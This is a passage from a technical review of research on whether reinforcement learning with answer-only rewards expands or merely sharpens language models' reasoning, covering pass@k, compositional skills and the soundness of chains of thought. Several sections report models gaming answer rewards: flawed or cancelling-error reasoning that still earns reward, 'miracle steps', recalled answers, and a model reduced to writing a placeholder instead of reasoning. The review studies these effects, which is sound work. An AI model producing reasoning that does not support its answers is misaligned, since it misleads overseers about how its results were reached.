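Most experiments on this question compare the base and trained models' pass@k at large $k$. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, training had a correct solution to select. If only the trained model ever solves it, training seems to have added some ability that the base model lacked.

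It is hard to show that a base model can never solve a problem, because a network gives every solution a probability above zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to 1.2% at 95% confidence. With 1,024 failures, the limit is still 0.3%.

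Lucky guesses can make a model seem able to solve problems it cannot. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@1024 on AIME is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the problems, unless someone also reads the solutions.

Pass@k is also an average over problems, and the average can hide opposite changes. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at A and much worse at B:

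| Model | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.02 | 16% | 55% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 0.90 | 0.001 | 45% | 50% | 61% |

The trained model scores higher than the base model with one attempt, but lower with eight or more. Once both models solve problem A within $k$ attempts, the comparison depends only on problem B. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, likewise explain the crossing of the two models' score curves as a polarisation of success probabilities. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a limit on how many times two such curves can cross.

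*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that training puts problems like B at risk, which the base model solves only rarely, because the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before a correct solution appears in the samples. It also predicts that problems the base model solves easily will stay solved. The model has no ability to lose on problems the base model cannot solve.

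### The curves that cross

The selection view goes back to *DeepSeekMath*, which found in 2024 that reinforcement learning improved majority voting but not pass@k. That result came from one instruction-tuned model and two tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison.

The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a version that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, using a reward for correct answers only. Each model generated up to 128 solutions per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, and up to 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME 2024. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and used a temperature of 0.6.

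The trained models solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two models trained with other recipes, led their base models by up to nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with few attempts, but also fell behind with more.

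On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The results on programming problems were similar, which matters because a wrong program hardly ever passes all its tests by luck. In the programming sample that Yue and colleagues list, the trained model solved one problem that its starting model missed.

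They also trained their own models on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested them on 821 others. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B over a long GRPO run.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
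| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and barely lowered pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. In a comparison of six algorithms, the trained models' pass@256 on Omni-MATH ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six finished slightly above the base model. So even in these data, the base model does not always overtake the trained models at large $k$, and much of the loss seems to come from training for too long.

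Part of the trained models' lead at small $k$ also comes from formatting. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.6% on MATH-500 with a suitable prompt, while Yue and colleagues, who gave it no examples, measured 34.5%. A poor prompt hardly matters with 256 attempts, since some solutions will come out in the right form anyway. The curves therefore cross more dramatically than they would if both models had started with good prompts.

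Less varied output explains some of the trained model's shortfall at large $k$, but apparently not all of it. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Whether the base model's successes are real

To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate under 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems the base model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning. On the remaining 18, the curves looked much the same. The base model had sound solutions for five of the six hard problems the researchers could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

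These numbers are small, and the solutions may have been judged too generously. One of the two base-model solutions shown as examples answers a question about 900 residents and their possessions. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The model didn't guess blindly, since its plan is sound, but its chain of thought is incorrect.

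Another test asked whether the trained model's solutions would look familiar to the base model. Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Low perplexity means that a model finds a text easy to predict. One study took two AIME problems and collected 16 solutions to each from both the base model and the trained model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for its own, so it would be quite likely to write those solutions itself. The study concludes that the reasoning was already present in the base model.

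Perplexity is too coarse to support that conclusion because it averages over every token in a solution. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of one in a million. That token adds 13.8 to the total negative log-probability but raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. The solution can therefore have an ordinary perplexity even though the base model would practically never find it. The evidence also comes from only two problems.

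Comparing reinforcement learning with distillation is more informative. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on long solutions written by its much larger model R1. The resulting model had higher pass@k than the base model at every $k$. So pass@k can rise even at large $k$, and a ceiling in the test can't fully explain the flat or falling curves after reinforcement learning. But the comparison does not hold the amount of training fixed, so it can't show that learning from a teacher is fundamentally different from reinforcement learning.

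The small differences in token choice and the flat probe scores that Bangera and Gupta measured also fit the selection view. But power sampling fails on hard problems, which suggests that training needs the reward to make its selection.

### One problem out of thirty

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) repeated the test on Qwen3-14B with 30 problems. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma titled the chapter on this result "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", and a longer run was cancelled because of the finding.

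The base model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19. A difference of one is well within chance. A problem with a 1% chance of being solved on each attempt has a 47% chance of being solved at least once in 64 attempts, so a second set of samples from the same model could easily change the count by one or more. Verma puts more weight on the ten problems that the base model failed, none of which the trained model solved. But zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Verma calls the result decisive for one set of experiments rather than a universal theorem, but even this narrower claim is too strong.

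### Problems that enter and leave

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, if it loses more problems than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) separates the gains from the losses by retesting, at each stage of ordinary training, only the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable, both among problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. Over time, the model stopped being able to solve other problems, which increasingly offset the gain. When the updates came only from the hardest group of training problems, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

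Some of these entries could be due to luck. If the base model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. A second set of 256 attempts would then have a 40% chance of solving the problem without any training. The right comparison for the trained model is therefore a fresh set of samples from the base model.

Small models have also improved on average without any special method. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) trained two base models with plain GRPO on MATH problems and measured pass@8 on MATH-500 and pass@64 on four contests. The average rose from 37.3% to 48.2% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 51.2% to 58.3% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

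Different settings may explain the disagreement with Yue and colleagues. Yu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which probably favors the trained model, because Yue and colleagues found that base models become incoherent above 1.0 while trained models do not. 64 attempts may also be too few for the curves to cross.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. In nine GRPO runs, Yu and colleagues paired each of three difficulty levels (easy, medium and hard) with groups of 4, 8 and 16 solutions per problem. Larger groups raised pass@256 when the training problems were hard and lowered it when they were easy. The drop presumably occurs because extra successes on a problem the model already solves only reinforce the same few solutions. If so, Yue and colleagues saw losses partly because GSM8K and MATH contain many problems that were easy for their models.

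### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that training for much longer expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model at large $k$. According to Verma's summary, their method also adds a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model. Verma did not test this method, and neither did Yue and colleagues, since their long run used no KL penalty and only one set of mathematics problems. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, so a penalty alone evidently does not solve the problem at large $k$.

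Resetting the reference model could in theory greatly increase the chance of solving a problem. With $\beta = 0.5$, one round of training to the KL-penalised optimum raises a one-in-a-million chance of success only to about seven in a million. But if the developer then makes the trained policy the new reference model, the next round multiplies the odds by $e^2$ again. After eight rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of $e^{16}$, or nearly nine million, and the success probability is 0.9.

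This assumes that each round reaches its optimum, which requires correct samples to learn from. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a developer who draws 64 solutions per problem will almost certainly see no correct one in the first round, and GRPO will get no training signal from that problem. Progress on it would then most likely come from training on easier problems that share some of the same steps.

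### Why better steps can unlock a long solution

Suppose a problem takes five steps, the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, and errors at different steps are independent. The model solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. If training raises the probability of getting each step right to 0.9, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

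| Success at each step | Five steps | Ten steps | Five steps, within 256 attempts | Ten steps, within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 0.0006% | 46% | 0.15% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 2.8% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With five steps, the base model has a roughly even chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so whether the problem counts as one it cannot solve depends on luck and on the number of attempts, $k$. At $k = 1024$, it would succeed at least once 92% of the time, and training would appear only to have made a rare solution common. With ten steps and the same change at each step, the base model would still almost certainly fail in all 1,024 attempts, while the trained model would solve the problem in a third of its attempts.

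The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. Training makes the correct steps more likely among those the model can already produce, so a solution that was practically unreachable becomes routine. It can't raise a step's probability from zero, so a problem that depends on an idea the model never produces stays unsolved.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested this directly with four small algebraic systems they invented, which would not have appeared in any model's training data. In one, the elements are triples of letters and the operation adds them position by position, starting again at A after Z, so that (A, C, Z) combined with (B, B, C) gives (B, D, B). They used GRPO to train six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 expressions with only one operation each, then tested them on 800 with two to five.

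Of the expressions that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success probability of at least 12.5% after training, and these averaged 60%. Luck can't explain a jump of that size, since 128 failures put the original probability below about 2.3%. Accuracy fell with the number of operations, roughly as the single-step accuracy raised to that number. Across expressions, the product of the step probabilities also correlated with success on the whole expression, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

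Training may have unlocked some expressions by teaching the models the required answer format. The grader accepted only an exact match in a box, so a model that didn't box its answers would fail even on problems it could solve. Rewards started near zero even on single operations, then rose sharply. Training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models mostly avoided this decline.

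### When a final-answer check teaches the right steps

In the single-step experiment, the check on the answer was also a check on the step. On a longer problem, the reward has to improve steps that it does not see. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, ask when this works. In their model, the policy already has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each step, and only the final result earns a reward. They define the task-advantage ratio of skill $j$ at step $s$ as

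$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{skill } j \text{ at step } s)}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{another skill at step } s)}$$

Training on successful solutions pushes the choice of a skill in the direction of $1 - 1/\rho$. If choosing the skill makes success more likely, the ratio $\rho$ is above 1 and training reinforces the skill. In the problem about Natalia's clips, halving 48 has a high $\rho$ at the first step because doubling 48 nearly always leads to a wrong total.

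If the right skill at every step has a ratio of at least $1 + \alpha$ for some fixed $\alpha$, and every other skill has a ratio below 1, training finds the correct sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of the sequence's length. Barzilai and colleagues show that this holds when each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by some factor and the model can sometimes recover.

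Training fails badly when partly correct work gets no reward. One example is a parity problem, in which the model must multiply together a hidden selection from a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. Any wrong selection gives the right product half the time, however close it is to the hidden one, so a single correct choice helps only if all the others are correct too. If the model starts by choosing at random, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, about 0.002 for ten numbers, and the training time grows exponentially with $d$.

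A weak base model can even make training converge on the wrong strategy. In another example, the input is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model makes two choices, each 1 or 2. Choosing 1 twice always passes the check, while choosing 2 twice passes only if the input was 1. Suppose the base model picks 1 with probability $p$ each time. If its first choice is 1, it then succeeds with probability $p$, and if its first choice is 2, with probability $(1-p)/2$. Choosing 1 first is therefore more likely to succeed only if $p$ is above 1/3. From $p = 0.4$, training reaches perfect accuracy. From $p = 0.25$, it converges on always choosing 2, which gives 50% accuracy, even though the base model sometimes chose 1 twice.

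The favourable result covers only the number of updates, and it assumes that the developer keeps sampling until a correct solution appears. If the model makes the right choice 30% of the time and recovers from half of its wrong ones, it passes each step with probability 0.65. It then completes a ten-step solution 1.3% of the time and a twenty-step solution 0.02% of the time. So even when training takes few updates, the number of samples needed to find a first correct solution can grow exponentially with the solution's length.

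### Whether models learn to combine skills

Improving individual steps is enough only if the model knows how to combine them. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studies this using functions that transform a string, where the model must predict the output. After a model had learned two functions separately, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one to the result of the other, including for pairs it had not seen combined. The model could then also handle chains of more than two functions.

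The model's ability to combine functions also carried over to a second task, provided it already knew that task's basic skills, even though it had never practised combining them. Training to predict the next token on the same data produced neither the ability nor the transfer. The blog version of *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* adds that the ability develops if the training problems themselves require combining functions.

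*Select and Improve* (2026) reported a less encouraging result. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system in which arithmetic wraps around. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the earlier SFT had included some two-part chains. Without them, it brought no improvement, although the model could do every part separately. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible explanation, given the arithmetic above, is that a model that has never chained two parts almost never completes a chain of three, so it has no successes to learn from. If it sometimes chained parts by accident, it would have successes to start learning from.

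Models combine skills less readily in mathematics problems. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of separate skills until accuracy on each was often above 69%, then tested them on problems that needed both. The gains almost never carried over reliably. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

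These results do not contradict those of Wang, Li and colleagues, whose models trained on single operations and solved chains of up to five. An expression such as $a \oplus b \oplus c$ shows which operations to carry out and in what order. The problems in *OMEGA* instead require the model to work out which skills apply and how they fit together, and making each skill more reliable does not help with that choice.

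Combined training problems can easily be made from existing ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to the first supplies a number for the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69.4% of three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from combining problems better and how much from solving each one more reliably. If success on each of the three parts is independent, a rise from 74% to 89% on each would produce the smaller model's whole gain.

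Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of solutions to Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree, with every smaller expression as a branch. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved problems with more numbers than the training problems had and used tree shapes that did not appear in training, which is hard to explain as recall of whole solutions. The models learned balanced expressions such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deeply nested ones. They still did less well on expressions nested on the right, such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$, perhaps because the model has to write the first number before working out what to subtract from it.

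### Helping the model to its first success

If a model never samples a correct solution to a problem, a developer can help it. Cai and colleagues sort the training problems by how many attempts the current model needs, up to 256. They pick 20 to 43 that the model solves rarely or not at all, have a stronger model write solutions, and run SFT on those solutions. They then run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and they run the whole cycle three times.

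In tests on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the new method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new method solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had left unsolved in total. The counts imply that another 38 problems, which the base models had solved, became unsolved. If only chance were involved, the numbers of problems gained and lost should be about equal, so most of this change is real.

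The gain may not come from a change in reasoning, though. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 20.3% on MATH-500 in these tests, while Zhu and colleagues measured a Qwen3 model half its size at 94.5% on MATH with thinking mode on. A version of Qwen3-8B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored just 15.2%. Models this strong must have been failing for some reason other than weak reasoning, such as the prompt or a length limit. Training on the teacher's solutions, which were complete and put the answer in a box, could have fixed that directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B also tripled pass@256 on AIME 2025, from 12.2% to 36.7%, and did slightly better than the curriculum.

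The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are stronger evidence. Ordinary training lowered its pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, while the curriculum raised it to 88.0%. But the method includes between 60 and 103 solutions from a stronger model over the three rounds, and Cai and colleagues do not report a run that uses those solutions without reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already argued that learning from a teacher can expand the range of problems a model can solve. These experiments support that argument but do not establish whether reinforcement learning does more than make the new solutions reliable.

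Hints are a lighter form of help. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) puts the beginning of a correct solution into the prompt during training. On hard MATH problems, this raised the average reward from 0.091 with no hint to 0.790 with the full solution. But the model then learns to solve problems with hints, which it won't have in a test. Earlier hint-based methods did worse than plain GRPO with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

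Agrawal and colleagues correct for the mismatch by weighting each solution according to how likely the model would be to write it without the hint. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, the correction multiplies the weight of correct solutions by $p/q$ on average and that of incorrect ones by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had accuracy 3.9 points higher on standard tests than with plain GRPO.

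The same formula limits how much hints can help. With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.8$, a correct solution keeps about 1% of its weight, while an incorrect solution's weight is multiplied by about five. As $p$ approaches zero, the correct solutions drop out of the update, leaving only the incorrect ones. To reinforce a solution the model could not have found without the hint, a developer has to drop the correction and hope that what the model learns with the hint carries over to the problem without it.

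## Whether better answers rest on sounder reasoning

In most of these experiments, the reward depends only on the final answer. A model might solve the problem about Natalia's clips like this: "Half of 48 is 26, so she sold 26 clips in May. Altogether she sold 48 + 26 = 72." Half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 26 is 74, but the two mistakes cancel and the final answer is right. If one other solution in a group of eight also ends in 72, GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.73, and the update makes the model more likely to write that half of 48 is 26.

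*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the flaws in solutions that reached the right answer, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained on answer rewards. The most common flaw was a transformation that the model had not shown to be allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. In other solutions, an error did not affect the answer, as when a model finds $x = -5$ instead of 5 but the question asks for $|x|$. Others contained what the researchers call miracle steps, where the working breaks down and the right answer then appears with no derivation. When the model had to answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This suggests that the model sometimes recalls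 the answer, though Mang and colleagues call the link correlational.

### Why sound chains could win on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that answer rewards still favour sound reasoning indirectly. They assume that a sound chain of thought reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$, a flawed one with probability $\beta$, and that $\alpha > \beta$. If a fraction $p_c$ of the model's chains are sound, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

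$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{flawed}] = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound chains have a positive average advantage and flawed ones a negative one, so Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes sound chains more common.

If 20% of a model's reasoning chains are sound ($p_c = 0.2$), and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time ($\alpha = 0.9$) and flawed ones 10% of the time ($\beta = 0.1$), the model is right 26% of the time. The average advantage is +1.46 for sound chains and −0.36 for flawed ones. But a flawed chain that reaches the right answer still gets an advantage of +1.69, the same as a sound chain that does.

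The assumption also allows training to reward some flawed reasoning more than sound reasoning. Suppose 5% of the model's solutions use a flawed shortcut that gives the right answer 95% of the time, while the other flawed chains succeed about 4% of the time. Flawed chains overall still succeed 10% of the time, so the theorem holds. Yet the shortcut's average advantage is +1.57, higher than that of sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce biases from pretraining that happen to give the right answer.

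The theorem also does not imply that correct answers will rest on sound reasoning more often. At the KL-penalised optimum, the probability of every correct solution rises by the same factor, so the share of correct answers with sound reasoning does not change. In the example, that share starts at 69% and stays there however accurate the model becomes. Sound reasoning becomes more common overall only because wrong answers become less common.

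The theorem treats each problem separately, but a model uses the same parameters for every problem, which may favour sound reasoning more than the theorem does. Knowing how to halve a number helps on many problems, whereas two mistakes that cancel in one problem will seldom cancel in another. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found some evidence for this. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and followed the problems that it initially solved less than 10% of the time. On 30% of these, its success rate stayed below 10% even though it had sampled correct answers during training. Reusing earlier correct solutions did not help.

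The gradients of the correct solutions to these hard problems that the model did not learn had little in common with those of other problems. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, also rated the reasoning in these solutions lower. That reasoning hardly improved with training, while the reasoning on the hard problems that the model did learn improved substantially. One of the unlearned problems is to find the volume of a region in space. The model described the region as a flat square of area 256, multiplied by 1/8 without justification and got 32, which is correct.

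### Counting only answers with a sound chain

To measure soundness, Wen and colleagues use a stricter version of pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one or overtook it. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon produced solutions with correct reasoning, and training brought no improvement on Minerva Math.

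The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems are newer than the base model. Some of the base model's successes on AIME 2024 look like recall. In one solution about a tetrahedron, it filled in a determinant with wrong entries, never evaluated it, and then gave the correct answer, 104. But Yue and colleagues found sound base-model solutions to most of the hard AIME 2024 problems they could judge.

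Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and checked solutions along the way. The share of correct answers backed by sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly on nearly every attempt, but many of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

All these results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) tested what appears to be the same model on 292 human-graded competition proofs. It agreed with the human grade on 70.7%. Since 36% of the proofs were correct, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 64%. Two human graders agreed with each other 90.4% of the time.

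Wen and colleagues ran the judge three times on each chain and reported results for chains that passed at least one run, at least two, and all three. They argue that repetition quickly removes the judge's errors, but this is true only if the errors are independent. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested the judge, a majority vote over five runs raised its accuracy only to 71.3%, so the judge mostly repeated the same mistakes.

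A lenient judge would probably not have produced the gap on AIME, because leniency helps the base model when it has many attempts. If the base model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 20 times, and the judge passes each flawed chain with probability 0.1, the judge will accept at least one 88% of the time. A harsh judge is a more plausible source of bias. The judge was instructed to treat missing steps as errors, so part of the gap may come from the trained model writing out its work more fully. However, Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand, and AIME solutions may be easier to judge than olympiad proofs.

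*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result on the same collection of training problems. Before training, 20% to 40% of the correct answers from three models had flawed reasoning, as judged by Qwen3-32B. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was then trained with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed at about 30%, as expected at the KL-penalised optimum. The two experiments used different models and judges, and it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

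Evidence from other step-by-step comparisons is thin. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, had GPT-4o label errors in GSM8K solutions before and after GRPO. On problems that both models solved, GPT-4o more often found no errors in the trained model's solutions. But its labels were only 57.8% accurate against human labels, and they warn that steps without visible errors may not form a valid argument. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), which used o4-mini as the judge, reports that on causal-reasoning problems, reinforcement learning reduced derivation, copying and arithmetic errors in a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions more than SFT did.

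### Whether the model uses what it writes

A chain of thought can be sound without having any effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this by cutting the chain off after each token and making the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of its original answer after the first $k$ tokens and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ of them. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

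$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k,\, p_T\big)$$

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. CIR is near zero if the model would have given the same answer without writing anything. It also falls if the model settles on the answer early and spends the remaining tokens checking it, so a low value isn't always a bad sign.

Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the written steps are enough to determine an answer. They delete the answer from the chain and have GPT-4o-mini follow the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

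The experiments used GRPO to train instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises such as rotating a matrix, counting bits or solving a small sudoku. For the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

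In many of these tasks, the model didn't need the reasoning chain. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, with no reasoning. Direct answering was about five percentage points more accurate on average on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but training with reasoning was 18 points better on tasks where at least one measure stayed higher.

CIR and SR both improved when Yu and colleagues changed the training. They picked eight tasks on which both measures were close to zero and ran SFT on reasoning written by o3-mini before starting reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding CIR or SR to the answer reward, without any expert examples, generally raised both measures and left final accuracy about the same. SR still improved when they removed restatements of the question from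 the chain, so the model wasn't simply copying the question. The extra rewards did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do. Rewarding CIR could also encourage a model to put off settling on an answer without reasoning any better.

### How far the results conflict

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest, because both groups found that reasoning on difficult mathematics improved by their own measures. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Part of the accuracy gain may come from format, since 11% is a low start for an instruction-tuned model. The declines occurred mostly on tasks where training raised accuracy by less than 50 points, many of which the model could learn without written steps.

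The measures also test different properties, as four possible solutions to the clips problem show.

| Solution that ends in 72 | Chain is sound | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps that the model needs | Yes | High | High |
| "Half of 48 is 26" and "48 + 26 = 72" | No | Can be high | Can be high |
| Correct steps, but the model already knew the answer | Yes | Low | High |
| "I will work out the total", then 72 | No | Low | Low |

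The solution with two cancelling errors can have a high SR because GPT-4o-mini only has to reach the same answer both times. It might compute 48 + 26 = 74 each time, which is neither the model's answer nor the right one. An increase in CIR and SR is therefore not evidence that the steps are valid. Even if they are valid, the model may not have relied on them. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made the chains of image-quality rating models more useful, but the trained models depended on them less.

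### Rewarding the whole proof

Grading complete proofs is a stricter test than checking final answers. Dekoninck and colleagues had former olympiad contestants and finalists grade the working behind correct answers to recent competition problems. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had scored about the same on final answers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that models with similar answer scores can differ greatly in how well they justify their answers.

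Mang and colleagues compared training that rewards correct final answers with training that rewards whole solutions, scored by a grader against a list of criteria for each problem. The model trained on answer rewards found the right answer to 57.9% of AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts, but only 26.7% when Gemini-2.5-Pro also had to accept the reasoning. The model trained on whole solutions reached 62.6% on this stricter measure. Gemini-2.5-Pro also wrote the criteria used in training, which could favour the new method, though a comparison with human grades found no such bias. The experiment does not show whether answer rewards made the reasoning better or worse than the base model's.

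Several recent projects reward models for their proofs instead of their final answers. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model with GRPO on proofs graded by another language model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra on 9,597 proof problems and reports rapid improvement on 133 others, as judged by GPT-5.5. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that learned from textbooks improved its proof accuracy from 51.5% to 79.5%. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) avoids a fallible judge by having the model write proofs in the formal language Lean. The model gets a reward of 1 only if Lean's compiler verifies the complete proof, so it gets no reward for a proof in which two mistakes cancel out.

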